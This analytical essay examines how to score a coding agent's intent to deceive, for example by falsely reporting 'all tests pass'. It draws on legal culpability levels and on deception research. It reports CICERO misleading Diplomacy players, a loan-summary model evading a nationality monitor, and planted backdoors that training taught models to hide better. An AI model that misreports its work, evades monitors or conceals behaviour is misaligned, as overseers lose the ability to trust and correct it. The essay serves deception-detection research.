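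Coding sessions would suit a first attempt at scoring intent better than conversation. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that when a model only talks, there is no clear separation between what it says and what it does. If it contradicts itself, it isn't obvious which statement reflects its belief. The paper suggests studying models that act in an environment. If a coding agent writes "all tests pass" and then goes back to edit a failing test, the edit is some evidence of what it believed.

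The experimenter could measure evaluators' credences after each kind of message by paying them according to a proper scoring rule, under which people earn most on average by stating the probability they actually hold. If individual credences vary with a standard deviation of 0.25, then 100 readings per message give an average accurate to about 0.025, which is easily enough to distinguish a credence of 0.9 from one of 0.6.

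The test for telling strategy from habit requires evaluators who differ in what convinces them, and none of the studies above used such a group. Wen and colleagues used only experienced people, which they list as a limitation, and Abdulhai and colleagues used only unsuspecting listeners.

Finally, the experimenter has to run the whole task many times and count the messages the model sends. Language models assign a probability to each word they write, but Arghal and colleagues found that reading off the probability of "all tests pass" fails for a model that reasons first. The randomness is in the reasoning, and by the end of it the model gives almost all the probability to one answer. Ten runs would be far too few, because fitting β to ten random choices produces an average score of 0.05 nats, more than the 0.02 nats of a model that sends the convincing message 60% of the time. Distinguishing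 60% from 50% takes about 200 reports on flawed tasks.

Those reports take only computer time to produce, so the evaluators would be the main expense. Three kinds of message and two kinds of evaluator, with 100 readings of each combination, would require 600 judgements. At ten minutes each, they would take 100 hours, compared with 150 for Wen and colleagues' study.

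## Could a score replace a yes-or-no verdict on intent?

A score would be more useful than a verdict to a developer deciding whether to release a coding model. Suppose retraining costs $50,000 and releasing a strategist would do $1 million of damage. If retraining works, it is worth the money whenever the probability that the model is a strategist exceeds 5%. For a hobbyist's tool that could do only $100,000 of damage, the cut-off is 50%. Both developers still need a threshold, but a score lets each set it by weighing the cost of retraining against the possible damage, whereas a yes-or-no verdict would give both the same answer.

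Both developers need a probability, and MEG isn't one. The odds of strategy against habit are closer, because someone can convert them into a probability by combining them with a prior estimate of how likely strategy was. A single average can also hide the worst case. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) sorts research projects into four risk levels by their worst result on any of five dimensions. A developer could similarly act on the highest belief score from any kind of task.

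Assigning blame is different, because a court has to decide whether the accused had the intent that the crime requires. Software can't currently commit a crime, so the blame falls on people, if on anyone. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, notes that someone who uses software as a tool for a crime is guilty of it, but that the owner's position is less clear when the software learned the behaviour by itself. He thinks an agreed definition of intent for algorithms would make it harder for owners to plead ignorance. A score might do the same, since a developer who had watched it rise for months would find it hard to claim surprise. The court would still have to decide how high the score had to be for the developer to count as having known.

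Researchers who build lie detectors also need yes-or-no verdicts, to label the transcripts they use for training and testing. They could train a detector to predict a score instead, but whoever acts on its warnings would have to choose the threshold for raising one.

### What grades add

There is no sharp boundary between habit and strategy. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* adapts a scheme from animal research. The scheme separates passive deception, such as a stick insect's camouflage, from conditioned responses and from deception that works through the target's beliefs, such as a poker bluff. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets it into the garden, or it may be trying to fool its owner. The paper suggests watching whether the dog keeps whining once the owner is clearly sceptical. Continued whining would be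 evidence of conditioning.

But one dog may give up after a day and another after a month, and a coding model can also fall in between. If it makes false claims to 90% of trusting evaluators and 50% of sceptical ones, it adapts a little to its readers and scores 0.08 nats in the balanced test. A yes-or-no verdict would have to classify this slight adaptation as either intent or no intent.

Scores can also show change during training. Suppose a developer runs the balanced test on four checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages. The checkpoints send the more convincing message 50%, 60%, 75% and 90% of the time, so their scores are 0, 0.02, 0.13 and 0.37. These scores are comparable because the task and the evaluators stay the same. With enough data, a yes-or-no test would return "no" for the first checkpoint and "yes" for the other three, but it would not show that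 the model was getting steadily better at being believed.

The developer can also report the score's uncertainty. If the second checkpoint's 60% comes from 200 reports, the 95% confidence interval is about 53% to 67%, which corresponds to scores between 0.002 and 0.06. Readers can then see that the effect is probably real but small.

### One message at a time

A user who receives one false report usually wants to know about that report, but MEG describes a policy across many cases. One could try splitting the score by message. For a model that sends the more convincing message 90% of the time in the balanced test, each convincing message contributes log 0.9 − log 0.5, or 0.59 nats, and each unconvincing one contributes −1.61. For a model that always claims success, every message contributes zero.

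So when each model writes "all tests pass" to a trusting evaluator, the statement scores 0.59 for one model and zero for the other, even though the words and the situation are the same. The difference comes entirely from what the two models wrote to other people. The model that scored 0.59 may still have misread the log this time and believed what it wrote.

The law judges intent on a particular occasion. Ashton counts an outcome as intended only if the agent intended it when it acted. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a dispute over trades between automated systems at about 250 times the market rate, the Singapore Court of Appeal looked at the programmer's state of mind when he wrote the pricing rule, months before the trades. For a single coding report, the corresponding evidence would be the model's reasoning in that session, or an action such as going back to edit a failing test. A high belief score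 makes a strategic explanation more plausible before anyone examines that evidence, but can't replace it.

### Comparing scores across tasks

Since the maximum score grows with the number of decisions and options, the obvious way to compare tasks is to divide by it:

$$\frac{\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)}{\sum_{D}\log|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}.$$

This division gives a number between 0 and 1 and works in simple cases. For example, a model that sends the convincing message 75% of the time scores 0.13 on one report and 2.6 on twenty separate reports, but both scores become 0.19 after division.

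Dividing the score by its maximum fails when some decisions have nothing to do with the goal. Suppose a session contains twenty binary decisions, but only the last, the closing message, can affect the evaluator's belief. A perfect persuader scores 0.69 out of a possible 13.9, or 0.05. The same model gets 1 if the analyst counts only the message. A developer could therefore make any model look harmless by including enough irrelevant decisions, such as choices of variable names.

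Division also doesn't stop the score from depending on which messages are listed. For a model that always claims success, the score is 0.05 if the list has nine equally convincing claims of success and one admission of failure, but 1 if it has one claim and nine admissions.

One could instead divide the score by the highest score any policy could earn in that task by raising the evaluator's credence. The persuader in the long session then gets 1, and so does the always-claiming model under either list. But the ratio doesn't show how strong the evidence of intent is. If nine out of ten messages would convince the evaluator, always convincing it is weak evidence of trying to, yet the ratio is still 1. An analyst who reports a ratio should probably also report the raw score and the list of options.

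### Strong evidence or strong intent?

A high score shows that the goal predicts the model's behaviour well, but not how much the model would give up for the goal. Suppose two models always send the more convincing message when they give up nothing to send it. Both score 0.69. If sending it means leaving part of the coding task undone, one model switches to the other message when that part reaches 1% of the task, while the second switches only when it reaches half.

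MEG can't detect this difference in the free test, because it ignores the scale of the utility function, and the fitted β only reflects the choice of units. The model may value being believed a little or a lot, but it behaves the same way if nothing competes with that goal. Conversely, a model drawn strongly to being believed and almost as strongly to honesty might send the convincing message 60% of the time and score 0.02.

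Measuring how strongly a model aims to be believed requires a test that varies how much work it must sacrifice, and a utility function that includes both the evaluator's credence and the rest of the task. The best-fitting weights then show how much work the model will sacrifice to be believed. A developer needs to know this to predict what the model will do under pressure, but a court mostly doesn't, because in law a person can intend something without wanting it much, or at all. Ashton repeats a standard example of a patient who goes to the dentist expecting pain, and who intends the pain in the law's wider sense without wanting it.

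### Purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence

The law already grades states of mind, but not along a single scale. For most offences, the *Model Penal Code*, a template that many American states have adapted, requires that a person acted purposely, knowingly, recklessly or negligently. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* lists these from most to least culpable and explains that they replace vaguer words such as "maliciously".

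People act purposely when a result is their "conscious object", and knowingly when they are aware that it is "practically certain" to follow. They act recklessly when they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligently when they should have been aware of such a risk, even if they weren't. These definitions apply to the coding case, where the result is the evaluator's false belief, as follows.

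| Level | What the coding model does | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Writes "all tests pass" so that the evaluator will believe it | A belief score from a test that varies what convinces her |
| Knowledge | Has some other aim, but is practically certain that she will be misled | What the model believes about the code and about her |
| Recklessness | Knows it hasn't run the tests and that they may well fail, but claims success | Its awareness of the risk, and a standard for acceptable risk |
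| Negligence | Overlooks that it skipped the tests, when a careful engineer would have noticed | A standard of care |

The belief score is directly relevant only to purpose. Purpose concerns what the choice was meant to achieve, knowledge concerns a probability, and the two lower levels depend partly on a standard that society sets. The levels also can't be ranked by probability alone. In Ashton's example, an assassin shoots from so far away that he will almost certainly miss. If he hits, he killed on purpose, which ranks above causing a near-certain death as a side effect.

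A low chance of success need not lower a model's MEG score, just as it need not rule out intent in law. If one message has a 1% chance of convincing the evaluator and the other has none, a model that always sends the first gets the maximum score of 0.69. MEG and English law differ on impossible attempts. English courts can convict someone of attempting to murder a person who is already dead, because they judge the attempt on the facts as the accused believed them to be. Under MEG, a model that tries to persuade an evaluator who never opens its messages scores zero.

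A zero belief score also doesn't rule out the lower levels, such as knowledge. A model might read the log, expect the evaluator to believe its message, and still write "all tests pass" out of habit. It would know that it was misleading her, even though that wasn't its purpose. Ashton's definition of direct intent goes further, because one clause treats an outcome as aimed for if the agent chose an action when it foresaw that another was less likely to cause that outcome. The habitual model could have admitted failure, so under that clause it directly intends the false belief. Ashton defends the clause by saying that courts infer aims from actions this way, as when someone points a loaded gun at a person's head and fires.

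Ashton expects algorithms to do most of their harm through side effects, so the second level may matter more than the first. In *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), he gives a formal test for it. An agent that intends some outcome also obliquely intends a side effect if, by its own estimate, either of these holds:

$$P(\text{side effect}\mid\text{action})>C,$$
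$$P(\text{side effect}\mid\text{action, intended outcome})>C.$$

The second line covers plans that will probably fail. Suppose a plane's owner plants a bomb to collect the insurance, and the bomb has only a 1.5% chance of going off. The passengers will probably live, but they will die if the owner's plan succeeds. Similarly, suppose the coding model's goal is approval, it gets approval for 30% of its false reports, and the company automatically tells customers about every approved repair. A false report then has only a 30% chance of misleading customers, but it is certain to mislead them if it is approved, so their false belief counts as obliquely intended.

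This test doesn't use the agent's utility for the side effect, so it works even if we don't know whether the agent cared. But it needs a threshold, C, which Ashton doesn't specify. Legal phrases such as "practically certain" imply a value close to 1.

The customers are misled exactly when the evaluator approves, so the MEG score for misleading them equals the score for winning approval. An analyst who computed only the first score would find apparent evidence that the model aimed to mislead people it may never have considered. To test whether misleading them was a purpose or a side effect, the analyst could switch off the announcements and check whether the model's reports change.

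Civil law requires even less purpose. The English tort of deceit requires a false statement of fact, knowledge that it is false, an intention that the victim act on it, and a loss when the victim does. Ashton cites an argument that knowing the victim would almost certainly act on the statement is enough to establish the intention. If a person had written "all tests pass" when three had failed, a court might not need to decide whether the person's goal was to be believed.

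### Defining deception by its effects

Some researchers would drop the question of intent. In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) define deception as systematically causing false beliefs to achieve some outcome other than the truth. They don't require that a system literally have beliefs or goals. One of their main examples is CICERO, Meta's system for playing the board game *Diplomacy*. Playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, promised to defend England if anyone invaded there, and then told Germany it was ready to attack. Park and colleagues think that if systems like this spread false beliefs, debates about definitions are little comfort, whatever is happening inside the systems.

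*AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) defines deception more formally. A signal is deceptive if the receiver's resulting action benefits or could benefit the sender, the action is rational given what the receiver believes, and the receiver's belief differs from the sender's. By this definition, a coding model that reads test failures and still writes "all tests pass" deceives the evaluator, even if it does so from habit.

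An experimenter can measure an evaluator's false belief without settling what the model wanted, and for many harms that measurement is enough. Although *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* focuses on strategic deception, it accepts that developers can measure flattery in a model's outputs and correct it with ordinary training. Strategic deception needs separate treatment because a model that understands its situation might work against the correction.

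Effects measured with one group of evaluators also don't predict effects with another. On flawed tasks, the strategist and the habitual model mislead trusting evaluators equally, but only the strategist misleads the sceptical evaluators from the balanced test. A developer who had measured only trusting evaluators couldn't have predicted that hiring sceptics would solve the problem with the habitual model but not with the strategist.

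A defender of judging by effects could propose measuring them with more kinds of evaluator. That would work, but it would in effect bring back the test for strategy. Chen and colleagues do something similar to separate deception from hallucination, meaning content that a model fabricates by mistake. Their criteria for strategy are that a signal becomes more likely as it becomes more useful to the sender, recurs in similar contexts, and changes what the receiver does. The habit of writing "all tests pass" recurs and changes what trusting evaluators do, but it doesn't become more likely when it is more useful, so it fails the first criterion even though it would count as deception under their definition.

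They also rely on some mental terms, because they compare the receiver's belief with the sender's. Applying them therefore still requires knowing what the model takes to be true.

### Labels for lie detectors

Researchers need clearly deceptive and clearly honest examples to test a lie detector, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that they don't have enough. In one experiment it discusses, a model summarised loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decisions. The reward favoured applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to hide its reasons, or it may have learned a reflex of writing harshly about some nationalities.

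Other cases are unclear because the model may not treat the situation as real. One prompt in MASK, an honesty benchmark that the developer xAI uses in its risk framework, casts the model as a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered in character, describing how it snapped to attention with a steady gaze, and assured him that the documents were safe. MASK would label this answer dishonest, but it reads like fiction. When the researchers asked Gemini who would likely write prompts like those in MASK, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

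A prompt can also change what a model believes. After the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, they had trouble getting it to say otherwise, even when they told it to stop role-playing. They suspect that Gemini had come to believe the claim, in which case calling itself Qwen wasn't a lie.

Labels taken from a model's written reasoning avoid some of this, because a written plan to deceive leaves little doubt about intent. But an output is labeled honest if the plan to deceive behind it was never written down, so a detector could score well on these labels by spotting incriminating words and still miss any model that doesn't write out its plans.

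Graded labels would help with the loan case, where the doubt is about how far the model adapts to its reader, but they would hide the other doubts. Suppose 100 transcripts all get a label of 0.5 because nobody can tell whether the model was lying or writing fiction, when half are lies and half are fiction. A detector that outputs 1 for every lie and 0 for every piece of fiction would have a squared error of 0.25 on each transcript. It would score worse than a detector that always outputs 0.5, which matches the labels perfectly but can't tell lies from fiction.

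Separate labels would keep more information. An annotator could record whether the model believed the work was flawed, whether it treated the situation as real, and whether its messages changed with what the reader would believe. The belief score could supply the last label, but only for a whole set of sessions. Researchers could then check whether a detector can distinguish a strategist's false claims from a habitual model's. They would have to make sure that the detector wasn't just recognising each model's prose style.

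### Training against the score

If a low belief score is good, a developer may be tempted to train for one. Suppose training uses flawed tasks in the balanced test, rewards the model with the evaluator's average credence, and subtracts a penalty of λ times the belief score. If s is the share of convincing messages, the model's total is

$$0.1+0.8\,s-\lambda\left(\log 2-h(s)\right),$$

and the best s satisfies

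$$\log\frac{s}{1-s}=\frac{0.8}{\lambda}.$$

This is the rate at which MEG's own model policy sends the convincing message when β = 1/λ. The penalty therefore pushes the model to choose its messages more randomly, which is not the same as making it honest.

With λ = 1, the model does best by sending the convincing message 69% of the time. Its score falls from 0.69 to 0.07, a drop of almost 90%. The evaluators' average credence in flawed work falls only from 0.9 to 0.65, and random messages would leave it at 0.5. The score exaggerates the improvement because it barely changes when the tendency to mislead is small, so the model is penalized very little for keeping the last part of that tendency.

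The penalty also doesn't depend on which evaluators receive the convincing messages. The model can still claim success to every trusting evaluator if it sends the convincing message to only 38% of the sceptical ones. If most real evaluators are trusting, they will notice no difference. Under a very heavy penalty, always claiming success is as good as always telling the truth, since both score zero. Training could turn a model that makes false claims strategically into one that makes the same claims automatically.

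A model that can recognise the test can also lower its score by behaving differently during it. Chen and colleagues expect efforts to suppress deception to select for more covert forms of it. Starace and colleagues point to experiments by Hubinger and co-authors, who planted hidden bad behaviour in language models and then tried to train it away. The behaviour survived, and training on examples designed to provoke it taught the models to conceal it better. Because the behaviour was planted, the result doesn't show how often ordinary training against a score would leave a model with hidden bad behaviour.

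It seems safer to reward accurate beliefs in the evaluator, as Abdulhai and colleagues did with a simulated listener, and to keep the belief score out of training so it can serve as a check. Even then, choosing between models by their scores applies some of the same pressure. Suppose a developer tests twenty checkpoints on 200 reports each, and all of them have a true rate of 60% for sending the convincing message. By chance, the lowest measured rate will be about 53.5%, which gives a score of 0.002 instead of the true 0.02. A developer who releases that checkpoint should score it again on new reports before publishing its score.
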